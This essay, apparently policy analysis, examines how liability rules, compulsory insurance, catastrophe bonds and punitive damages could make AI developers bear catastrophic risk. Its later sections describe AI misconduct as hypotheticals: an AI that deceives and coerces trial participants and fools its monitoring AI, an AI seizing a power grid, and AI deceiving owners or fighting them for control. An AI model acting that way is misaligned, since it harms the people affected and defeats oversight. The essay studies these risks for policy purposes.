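Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by about 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Blowouts are the closest outcome to a catastrophe, but this estimate is less certain because Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual producers and instead compared the whole state before and after the law. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51 percent, with a margin of error from about 5 percent to 97 percent.

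The figures show both effects economists expect from such a rule. The worst small producers left (selection), and those that remained broke fewer rules, which suggests they took more care. Shavell's minimum-asset rule would produce only the first effect. The Texas rule could produce both because producers had to satisfy an insurer that looked at their records.

Texas achieved this with modest bonds. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*, a company with 100 or more wells must post $250,000. Cleaning up one abandoned well typically costs $20,000 to $40,000, so cleaning up 100 would cost $2 million to $4 million. A small bond can force out a producer that no insurer will accept, but it gives a larger producer little reason to worry about the full cleanup cost.

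Fixed amounts also go out of date. The federal government set its minimum bonds for drilling on public land in the 1950s and 1960s and for decades did not adjust them for inflation, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2021). The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the bonds in place in 2022 covered 1.1 to 6.5 percent of clean-up costs. An amount fixed in law for AI developers could become too low much sooner, since a new model may be able to do far more harm than one released a year earlier.

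Companies can also pass the liability to a poorer company. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, especially when they bring in little revenue, and that these wells are particularly likely to go to low-revenue companies. Wells that change hands later produce about as much as similar wells, but their owners are less likely to plug them. A developer could likewise sell an ageing but dangerous model to a small company, unless the buyer had to meet the same capital or insurance requirement.

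### What insurers could see: fuel tanks and cars

Underground fuel tanks provide a direct test of whether it matters that insurers can observe how much care a firm takes. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency required petrol stations and other tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up public funds that met the requirement. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, however likely it was to leak, and fuel taxes provided most of the funds' money.

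By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. Both states still required coverage, but only Michigan's owners paid premiums that depended on risk. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

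*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the two states from 1990 to 2003. In Michigan, the yearly rate fell from 6.51 to 2.56 per 100 facilities after the change. In Illinois it fell from 5.23 to 2.82, partly because new federal standards were forcing owners everywhere to replace old tanks. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, that meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

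About half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout the period. They took more of their tanks out of service than similar stations in Illinois did, and fewer of their remaining tanks were old than otherwise would have been. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. The stations Michigan lost were more prone to leaks, though it did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did.

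Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve. Owners who feared higher premiums might also have hidden leaks, although they risked a federal fine of $11,000 a day and the loss of their coverage. Neither explanation easily accounts for the whole difference, and a comparison with Indiana gave similar results. But the evidence comes from one change in one state, and Yin and colleagues called for studies of the other states that later closed their funds.

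A regulator may also find insurance easier to enforce than safety rules. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) point out in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* that the regulator needs to check only that each gas station has a policy, while the insurer checks its fuel tanks. This works because a tank's age and material are easy to verify and predict leaks well. An insurer of frontier AI would need a comparable measure of catastrophic risk.

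Car insurance shows what can happen when insurers have less information about how their customers behave. They know a driver's record, but not whether the driver is speeding or looking at a phone today. The number of states requiring drivers to carry insurance rose from 22 in 1975 to 45 in 1997. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used these changes to study traffic deaths across the United States from 1970 to 1998.

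Cohen and Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose when a new law reduced the number of uninsured drivers. They studied changes in the law because cautious people may be more likely to buy insurance, which would make a direct comparison of insured and uninsured drivers misleading. They excluded states and years with "no-fault" rules, which limit lawsuits between drivers, because states often introduced these rules alongside such laws. They also estimated that no-fault limits on liability raised deaths by about 6 percent.

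The evidence is mixed, since an earlier study by Derrig and colleagues found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on fatality rates. But *On the road again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, found that states had higher traffic fatality rates when they raised the minimum amount of cover, which also points towards moral hazard.

Many drivers who buy insurance only because the law requires it have little that a court could take, so classic moral hazard should affect them less than it affects people with savings to protect. They also have a strong reason to avoid crashes, which could kill them. If insurance makes even these drivers less careful, lawmakers should not assume that fear of a catastrophe would keep AI developers careful once they were insured.

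### Capital rules for banks

Bank regulation is the closest model for a capital rule, because a few very large banks take risks that could ruin them and harm many other people. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, who take losses before depositors do. The international Basel III standards require core capital of at least 4.5 percent of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counted more heavily, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent.

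Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, of which $4 is shareholders' money and $96 is deposits. It can make an investment that is equally likely to gain $10 or lose $14, an average loss of $2. The shareholders gain $10 if it succeeds but lose only $4 if it fails, an average gain of $3. If they had put in $12 instead of $4, they would lose $12 if it failed, an average loss of $1, so they would turn the investment down.

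Banks present the same judgment-proof problem, except that depositors or their insurer bear the loss instead of accident victims. Shavell notes that economists who study bank capital often assume that governments insure deposits at a price that does not reflect risk, which encourages banks to make risky loans. Michigan's fuel tank fund had the same flaw. Depositors are also unlikely to know how risky their bank is, so they do not demand higher interest from a reckless one. One bank's failure can bring down others, much as one AI disaster might cause customers to abandon every developer.

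Bank capital rules would need a major change to work for AI. A bank's losses come mostly from assets it owns, so a regulator can set its required capital as a percentage of those assets. The harm an AI model could do is not tied to its developer's assets in this way. A 10 percent rule would require $1 billion of capital from a developer with $10 billion of assets and $20 billion from one with $200 billion, even if their models could cause the same catastrophe. A regulator would have to base the requirement on what a model can do and how widely the developer plans to release it.

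Reported capital can also be misleading. Silicon Valley Bank reported capital well above the minimum at the end of 2022, but its bonds had lost value almost equal to that capital. Accounting rules allowed it to exclude most of the loss, and the bank collapsed in March 2023. A developer's capital could disappear even faster if it consisted of shares in other AI companies, since the catastrophe that created the claims would also destroy the value of the shares.

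### Would the rule protect large companies from competition?

A requirement high enough to matter for catastrophic risk could limit the industry to a handful of companies. If developers had to meet a $300 billion minimum with their own assets, Alphabet and Microsoft would qualify based on their reported 2025 net assets, but Meta would not. Anthropic would have to raise roughly another $100 billion, and a start-up would have no realistic chance of qualifying.

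Small firms in other industries have also objected to requirements to post bonds or buy insurance. Wyoming opposed higher federal bonds for oil and gas wells, which critics said would price out small operators. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) reports that small developers make up about 80 percent of the state's registered operators and produce close to a third of its oil and gas. Petrol station owners made a similar complaint when the federal government required them to insure their tanks.

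The evidence partly supports them. In Texas, small producers did leave, and larger ones took over much of their output. But in Michigan, private insurance did not cause more stations to close than in Illinois. It typically added $1,000 to $3,000 a year to a station's costs, too little to ruin most owners. The effect on competition therefore depends on the size of the requirement relative to a firm's earnings, and on whether the firm can meet it with insurance.

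When a minimum-asset rule drives firms out of the market, some of those exits are a benefit. If a firm can compete only because victims would bear the cost of its accidents, its exit doesn't show that the rule is unfair. The rule is harder to defend when it excludes a careful start-up that could run a worthwhile business but cannot raise the required capital. It treats that start-up the same as a reckless one, yet lets a reckless developer operate if it has enough assets.

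Losing competitors may also do more harm in AI than in oil. Texas producers sell into a world market, so losing several hundred tiny ones hardly affects the price of fuel. If only two or three companies could release frontier models, they could charge more and would have more influence over how people use AI. They might also still race each other dangerously, as in the earlier example, where competition between just two developers led both to cut corners.

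If insurers can judge risk, requiring insurance is much less likely to entrench large companies than a minimum-asset rule. In the trillion-dollar example, a careful developer could enter with a little over $4 billion, compared with $200 billion or more under the asset rule. A developer that took no care would have to pay up to $20 billion for full cover, so a careful newcomer would have an advantage over a careless incumbent that also needed insurance. An incumbent with enough assets to pay for the whole catastrophe would not need a policy, but it would already have the right incentive to take care.

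If insurers could not judge risk, much of this advantage would disappear. They might charge every developer as if it were careless, or refuse to insure companies without a long record. Large developers could rely more on their own assets, while newcomers would have to pay whatever insurers asked.

A legislature can limit the damage to competition by applying the requirement only where a catastrophe is possible. A start-up that sells AI agents for irrigation might need enough capital or insurance to pay for flooded barns, while a company releasing a model that could help to build a biological weapon would need far more, whatever its size. Shavell also found that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the only likely victims are a firm's own customers. Customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer.

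Governments can also help small firms comply. Wyoming created a state-backed pool to provide financial assurance for oil and gas operators, with $45 million available to start it. The fuel tank funds kept small stations in business, but they charged safe and dangerous stations the same, and the funds in Michigan and Illinois ran out of money. A pool for AI developers would need to charge dangerous members more, so it would need a way to identify them.

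## Whether insurers and investors can price catastrophic AI risk

Compulsory insurance makes a developer safer only if an insurer will sell the policy and can tell careful developers from careless ones. In the trillion-dollar example, a developer with $100 billion had to buy about $201 billion of cover to meet a $300 billion requirement. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The developer in the example would need about 670 times as much.

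### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays claims to a few. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year, and the losses are independent. The insurer expects to pay about $100 million and will almost never pay more than $130 million. It can charge each company a little over $10,000 and keep a modest reserve.

Now suppose that a single event, with the same 1 percent chance, would hit all 10,000 companies at once. The average claim is unchanged, but if the event happens, the insurer owes $10 billion, and it must have that money ready. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting $10 billion at risk, the premium rises from about $10,000 to about $60,000.

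*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses a list that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982 into six tests of whether a risk can be insured. Losses must be independent of one another and accidental, and the insurer must be able to estimate their probability and size. The largest possible loss must be limited, and both sides must be able to accept the premium. The policy must not cover deliberate harm or make customers much more careless.

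Leung and colleagues applied these tests to the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many companies build their own products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply more than 80 percent of business deployments. One fault could therefore produce claims from thousands of companies at once. Leung and colleagues found that this risk fails the tests of independence, bounded loss and affordable premiums. It passes the moral hazard test because the companies buying the insurance do not control the model.

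A developer's own liability for a mass-casualty catastrophe, which Leung and colleagues did not test, looks harder to insure. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an insurer cannot spread the risk over many customers. Providers' records of past outages help insurers estimate the chance of another outage, but are almost no help in estimating the chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic. Moral hazard is also a bigger problem, because the developer decides how carefully to test its model.

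The test of bounded loss is easier to pass because an insurer can cap a policy's payout. The cap protects the insurer, but victims bear any harm above it that the developer cannot pay for. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and has a commercial interest in the market's growth, but the report's $50 billion ceiling is still only a twentieth of a trillion-dollar loss.

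### What insurers cover in late 2026

Specialist insurers now sell cover for many ordinary AI failures. Munich Re has insured companies against poorly performing AI models since 2018. Other insurers cover false answers, copyright infringement, leaked data and biased decisions. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public information up to May 2026. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they promised cover in 53 percent of the entries, were unclear in 28 percent and excluded the risk in 20 percent.

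Those figures probably overstate the available cover, because they rest largely on marketing material rather than signed contracts. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found much less cover in October 2025. It examined 14 AI risks across eight standard types of business insurance and marked about 80 percent of the combinations as excluded. Leung and colleagues included the new specialist products, while the Geneva Association looked at the policies most companies already hold.

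Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an insurer may have to pay for AI losses it never priced. The industry calls this silent coverage, and Trout and colleagues say it accounts for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers have begun to remove it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

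CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April 2026. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

The limits on the new policies are tiny compared with a catastrophe.

| Cover | Limit | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
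|---|---|---|
| Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, per customer | $25 million | 0.0025% |
| AIUC, per customer | $50 million | 0.005% |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.03% |
| Upper end of what Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover | $50 billion | 5% |

Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, do not close this gap. They too rely on covering risks that are unlikely to occur together, and they need the same capital to pay for hurricanes and earthquakes. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said the industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover frontier developers.

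Developers therefore carry most of the risk themselves. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. A captive can set money aside for victims, but it adds no outside money unless it buys reinsurance. Its managers also answer to the firm they are supposed to check. Developers limit their liability to business customers by contract, typically to a year's fees, but those limits would not stop claims by catastrophe victims who never signed the contracts.

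Larger policies would be expensive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports insurers' estimates, which suggest that a policy of a few hundred million dollars for catastrophic AI risk might cost 6 to 10 percent of its limit each year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. Trout expects that nobody would sell a policy much above $500 million unless the government intervened.

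At 6 percent, the $201 billion policy in the trillion-dollar example would cost about $12 billion, compared with a fair premium of $0.67 billion. Most of that price would reflect the insurer's uncertainty.

### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, whose work Trout builds on, compare insurers to regulators because both must judge which safety measures are worthwhile. Insurers can inspect a customer, charge it more, require safeguards or refuse to insure it. They also helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and paid for crash tests that led manufacturers to design safer cars.

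Anaesthesia is an encouraging example. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling records of malpractice claims and using them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say the project was widely seen as a major reason. But the project drew on many past claims, and an insurer of AI catastrophes would have none to learn from.

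Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. The potential gain is largest where firms would otherwise take far too little care. Trout thinks frontier AI is such a case, because developers may be judgment-proof, race each other for customers and have overconfident founders.

Insurers are more likely to achieve that gain when they have a few large customers, because a thorough inspection then costs little compared with the policy. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive much more attention. Specialist insurers also tend to do better than general ones. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Mutuals, which are owned by their customers, have the best record because those customers benefit directly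 from preventing losses.

Competition can discourage insurers from paying to make a developer safer, because a rival can then win that developer with a lower premium. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, and would create demand for it by requiring only the leading developers to buy cover for specified catastrophes. Each policy would have a limit of about $2 billion or more, and cover from a developer's own captive insurer would not count. A broader rule requiring many firms to hold about $100 million of cover would work less well, because insurers would probably sell cheap policies with little inspection and wait to see what claims arrived.

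A $2 billion policy recreates the judgment-proof problem for the insurer, which does not pay for harm above that limit. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and halving that risk would cost it $693 million. Halving the risk would save society an average of $5 billion a year but save the insurer only $10 million. The insurer therefore could not afford to offer a discount of more than $10 million, far less than the improvement would cost the developer.

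Trout accepts that a limit could weaken incentives, but expects the effect to be small if the limit is high, because firms may not take much more care beyond a certain level of damage. In the trillion-dollar example, care keeps rising until the firm has the whole $1 trillion at stake, so a $2 billion limit would be far too low for the premium to induce that much care.

The insurer could achieve more by refusing cover. If the law barred a developer from operating without a policy, the insurer could demand safeguards costing hundreds of millions of dollars, even though it had only $2 billion at risk. A mutual might hesitate to demand them, since the developers that own it would have to pay for them. But each developer would also want its rivals to be careful, because one company's disaster could damage the whole industry.

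### The record of cyber insurance

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often reduce harm in this way. Trout credits them with pointing out that competing insurers can benefit from one another's safety work, and with examples of insurers that underpriced risk to gain customers. Abraham and Schwarcz accept, however, that specialist insurers can be effective.

Cyber insurance is the closest test. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers have done little to improve their customers' security in more than two decades. Insurers usually assess a company with a long questionnaire. The answers may show that the company uses encryption or multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, but often don't show whether it has set them up properly. More accurate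 checks exist, but insurers fear that intrusive ones would drive customers to competitors.

Because insurers cannot measure security well, they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spends more on security often pays no less for insurance. Insurers also lack good evidence about which safeguards work. The lawyers they supply after an attack sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, in case it helps someone suing the company. This reduces the company's liability without reducing the risk, and the insurer loses the chance to learn from the attack.

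Past cyber claims were also a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced an unexpected surge of claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to insure, because its risks are more varied and there is no consensus on the best safeguards.

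Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the market as a whole fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but claims that year came to only 32 percent of American cyber premiums. Trout attributes the later jump in claims to the COVID-19 pandemic and notes that the ratio of claims to premiums has since returned to its earlier level.

This shows that cyber insurance can be profitable, which is consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's argument. An insurer can collect enough in premiums to make a profit while charging careful and careless customers the same, and Trout acknowledges that the figures provide little evidence of how accurately insurers price each customer's risk. Cyber insurers also protect their profits by excluding or limiting coverage for catastrophic losses, the kind at issue here.

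Insurers can require safeguards even when they cannot price them. Many cyber insurers now require multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have reduced the surge in ransomware attacks by requiring it earlier, but were competing too hard for customers to do so. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size could discourage the developer from releasing models too widely, although it would not reward better testing.

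CSIS draws a different lesson from the same history, in which cyber insurers never had pooled data on attacks or a reliable way to verify customers' security. It therefore wants governments to collect reports of AI incidents and license independent organisations to check AI systems. Schwarcz and Wolff also favour mandatory incident reports. Such reports should help insurers price common failures, but would be much less useful for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

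Experience with nuclear power suggests that insurers can sometimes estimate the likelihood of rare disasters with little data. In the 1970s, they put the chance of a serious reactor accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor operated, while a government report of the period put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout and colleagues say a later study found the insurers' figure about right.

At the insurers' rate, 100 reactors would have a serious accident about once every four years, often enough to expose a bad estimate fairly soon. If five AI developers each had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, they would cause one about every 200 years on average. Reactors also change slowly, while the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues.

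Insurers could test models directly instead of waiting for claims. Trout and colleagues propose regular tests and simulated attacks, with premiums based on the results. This could work for common errors and for specific weaknesses, such as a filter that is easy to bypass. But according to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate the most capable models because access was restricted and public tests were outdated. A legal right to inspect the models could solve the access problem, but insurers would still have to turn test results into the probability of a catastrophe.

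Trout finds that insurers do worst with dangers they have not imagined. Before the September 11 attacks, property insurers had not priced large-scale terrorism, and afterwards many stopped covering it. Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 because they already modelled pandemics, while insurers that covered lost business income had often overlooked the risk. Insurers may therefore be able to put some price on AI-assisted bioterrorism, which experts already worry about, but not on a kind of AI disaster that nobody has foreseen.

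### Liability behind the policy

Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, a legal researcher, argue that requiring developers to carry insurance does little unless they can be held liable. Liability insurance pays only what the customer legally owes. If courts would never hold a developer responsible for a catastrophe, an insurer could sell that developer a trillion-dollar policy for almost nothing and would have no reason to inspect its models.

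A developer's incentive to make its model safer shrinks in proportion to its expected liability, as in the example where neighbours could trace only one flood in four to the pump agent. If victims have a one-in-four chance of proving their case, a fair premium is a quarter of the expected harm, so making the model safer saves the developer only a quarter as much as it would under full liability.

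The type of liability also affects an insurer's incentive to improve safety. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by the usual practice in its industry. A single insurer covering every developer might therefore avoid research into better safeguards, because a higher standard would make its customers easier to sue. Trout prefers strict liability. Under that rule, better practice elsewhere doesn't increase what a developer owes, and the insurer's surest way to reduce claims is to prevent harm.

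Weil has also proposed requiring developers to hold more insurance cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. For example, a regulator might require $100 million of cover for a model that adds nothing to what a terrorist could find online, and $20 billion for one that gives substantial help with building a biological weapon. Unlike a fixed amount, this requirement would adjust to the capabilities of new models.

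Capability tests would set the amount of cover, but the insurer would still have to judge how well the developer controls the danger. Two developers might have equally capable models while only one protects its model well against theft. A developer would save money if its model did badly on the tests, so the regulator would need independent testers who could tell whether the developer was hiding what the model could do.

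The insurance requirement would be hardest to meet for the models that could do the most harm. If a model could do $1 trillion of harm and private insurers would cover at most $50 billion, requiring more than $50 billion of coverage would effectively ban the model for any developer that could not make up the difference. A ban might be right for some models, but insurers' refusal to cover a model is weak evidence that it is dangerous. They may refuse because they know too little about the risk, as many did with terrorism after 2001. Trout would regard a complete halt to AI development for lack of insurance as a "pyrrhic victory".

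### How AI catastrophe bonds would work

Insurers and reinsurers already pass some disaster risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, proposes similar bonds for AI.

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of protection for a year. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds to hedge funds and other investors. The company holds their money in safe assets, such as government debt, and the developer pays the investors a fee for taking the risk. If no catastrophe happens, the investors get their $100 million back. If one does, the company releases some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose that amount.

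Investors put up the money before anything goes wrong, so victims can receive it even if the developer is bankrupt. This is expensive because investors must put up the full amount, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year, and would want that 2 percent plus another 8 to 12 percent, or four to six times the expected loss, for taking an uncertain risk. The developer would pay 10 to 14 percent a year, or $10 million to $14 million on $100 million.

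The contract must define what counts as a catastrophe. It could pay only after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but might take years. It could pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power. That would be faster, but it might pay when no harm was done, or not pay for a disaster it didn't describe. It could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a set total, but then investors in one developer's bond could lose money because of another developer's carelessness. AI Frontiers suggests combining methods, for example by setting money aside after a measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

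Leung and colleagues think nobody has issued such a bond because there is no accepted trigger. An outage, for example, might be a poor measure of insured losses, since a model could go offline for a day and cause few of them, or cause large losses while still running.

The AI Frontiers proposal would charge each developer according to an independent rating of its safety, to encourage care. The proposed market is too small for this to have much effect. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million in total. A developer that halved its risk might save $5 million a year, again far less than the $693 million cost of doing so. Even if the market grew to $5 billion, each developer would pay $120 million at a 12 percent fee, and halving its risk would save about $60 million.

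The bonds might still reveal how large investors think the risk is. AI Frontiers argues that if investors demanded a much higher fee or refused to buy, the risk might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But the fee would be hard to interpret. Investors in existing catastrophe bonds have typically wanted three to six times their expected loss, so a 12 percent fee could mean an expected loss of 2 to 4 percent. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about their models than investors do, so somebody would still have to inspect the models before the fee was a useful measure of risk.

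The fee would also be a poor measure of how large the worst disasters could be. Like a judgment-proof developer, a bondholder with $100 million at stake loses the same amount whether the catastrophe costs $1 billion or $10 trillion.

Investors would also want more compensation for a loss that comes when their other investments are falling. A hurricane in Florida rarely moves global stock markets, but an AI disaster might cause AI shares to collapse. AI Frontiers suggests investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That works only if the markets stay open and the people on the other side of the bet can pay.

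The price of an AI bond does not reflect the very worst risks. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that makes the bond worthless but leaves the economy working, and another 1 percent chance of one that kills everyone. In the second disaster, an investor would lose everything whether they held the AI bond or ordinary government debt. They therefore ask for no extra return to bear that risk, and the price reflects only the first 1 percent.

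AI Frontiers nevertheless expects the bonds to make extinction less likely, because the safety standards they encourage would also protect against larger disasters. Trout and colleagues similarly suggest that insuring extinction-related risks may help control the risk of extinction itself. This is plausible for precautions that prevent both kinds of disaster, such as protecting a model from theft. The argument doesn't apply to precautions that matter only in the largest disasters, because neither an insurer with a $2 billion limit nor a bondholder would save money by asking for them.

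## Punitive damages for near misses

Insurers and bondholders have no financial reason to care about losses from a catastrophe beyond the most they could lose themselves. Weil proposes making the developer pay for those excess losses before any catastrophe happens. After a near miss, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

### Weil's proposal

Weil starts from the claim that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. But the developer creates the risk when it trains or releases the system, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Some smaller accidents arise from the same faults that could cause a catastrophe, and after a smaller accident the courts still work and the developer can still pay. Weil concludes that the court in such a case should "pull forward" the liability that the developer would escape after a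 catastrophe, even if nobody at the company was malicious or reckless.

In Weil's main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug and has trouble recruiting participants honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, conceals this from its human overseers, and deceives a less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

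Without the punitive damages, the company would pay about half a percent of the total. Weil considers the accident informative because the people who deployed the system presumably expected it to behave as intended. They could not have known that its failure would be so limited. A barn flooded because of a misread water gauge would reveal much less about the risk of a catastrophe.

The award covers only harms too large to insure, so the court has to set a threshold for those harms. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although the paper had used a threshold of $1 trillion. Weil would start with a low threshold and raise it for a developer that proved it could buy more cover. A developer with a $100 billion policy would then owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above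 $100 billion, which gives it a reason to buy the policy.

Weil would also charge for the risk of human extinction, which can account for most of the award. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a harm of $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the award. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people would add only $1 billion. Tort awards for deaths are usually lower than the regulators' figure, partly because they leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim, which Weil wants them to include.

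### The formula

When several people sue over the same system, the court has to divide the punitive damages between them. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, proposes this formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is all the harm from the system that the developer can be made to pay for. In the last fraction, which is a weight, EP measures how far preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury also prevents a catastrophe, and EA is its average across all the injuries. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent.

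Suppose the clinical trial system also made arithmetic mistakes in other patients' doses, which did another $10 million of harm. EP is 1 for the deceived participants and 0.2 for the patients given wrong doses, so the average is 0.6. The deceived participants share about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and the other patients share about $330 million. Without weighting by EP, each group would receive $1 billion.

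The weight is there because a developer will look for the cheapest way to avoid paying. It might prevent wrong doses by adding a calculator, which would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. To stop the deception, it might have to find out why the system deceives people.

However, the weight affects only how the plaintiffs divide the money. If EP were 0.2 for both groups, the average would also be 0.2, and the developer would still owe $2 billion. Under the formula, a developer can reduce its punitive damages only by reducing the risk of catastrophe or by causing no compensable harm. Weil wants developers to reduce the risk, but avoiding compensable harm could leave it unchanged.

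To estimate N, Weil suggests testing a system for each way it might cause a catastrophe. Some tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it, and others the chance that it would do it if capable. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of being able to take over a power grid, and a 0.5 percent chance of doing so if it can. The combined chance is 0.1 percent, so if the resulting blackout would cost $1 trillion, this route adds $1 billion to N. The total is a minimum, since the testers may have missed other routes to catastrophe.

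### Two other ways to set the award

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The court then sets total damages by dividing the harm by the chance of liability, as in the example of the floods that neighbours could trace only one time in four. If all 100 trial participants were certain to sue and win, this rule would add nothing to their $10 million, because the company would already be paying for all the harm it caused.

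Weil extends the same reasoning to harm that the developer risked but did not cause. Raising the damages for the catastrophe itself would achieve nothing, so Weil would make the developer pay for that risk in an earlier case, while it still has money.

Requiring malice makes little sense on this view of punitive damages. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts must award punitive damages for deterrence when a defendant has escaped liability before, even if its behaviour was not egregious. Calandrillo also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much. Polinsky and Shavell add that punitive damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault. This matters less for Weil, whose purpose is to make the company's costs reflect the risk it creates.

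The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a penalty for near misses. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, was concerned with "foom", in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control before they notice that its goals have changed. Hanson is less worried about this than many others are, but reasons that each such disaster should come with many near misses. A penalty for near misses would therefore cost developers a lot if the danger is real and little if it isn't. Hanson's formula for the damages is

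D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, N is how many of eight conditions contributed to that harm, and lawmakers would choose M and F. Three of the conditions are that the system is self-improving, acts as an agent, or handles a wide range of tasks. The other five are intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, a large change in the system's values, a fight between the system and its owners for control of it, and theft of other people's property.

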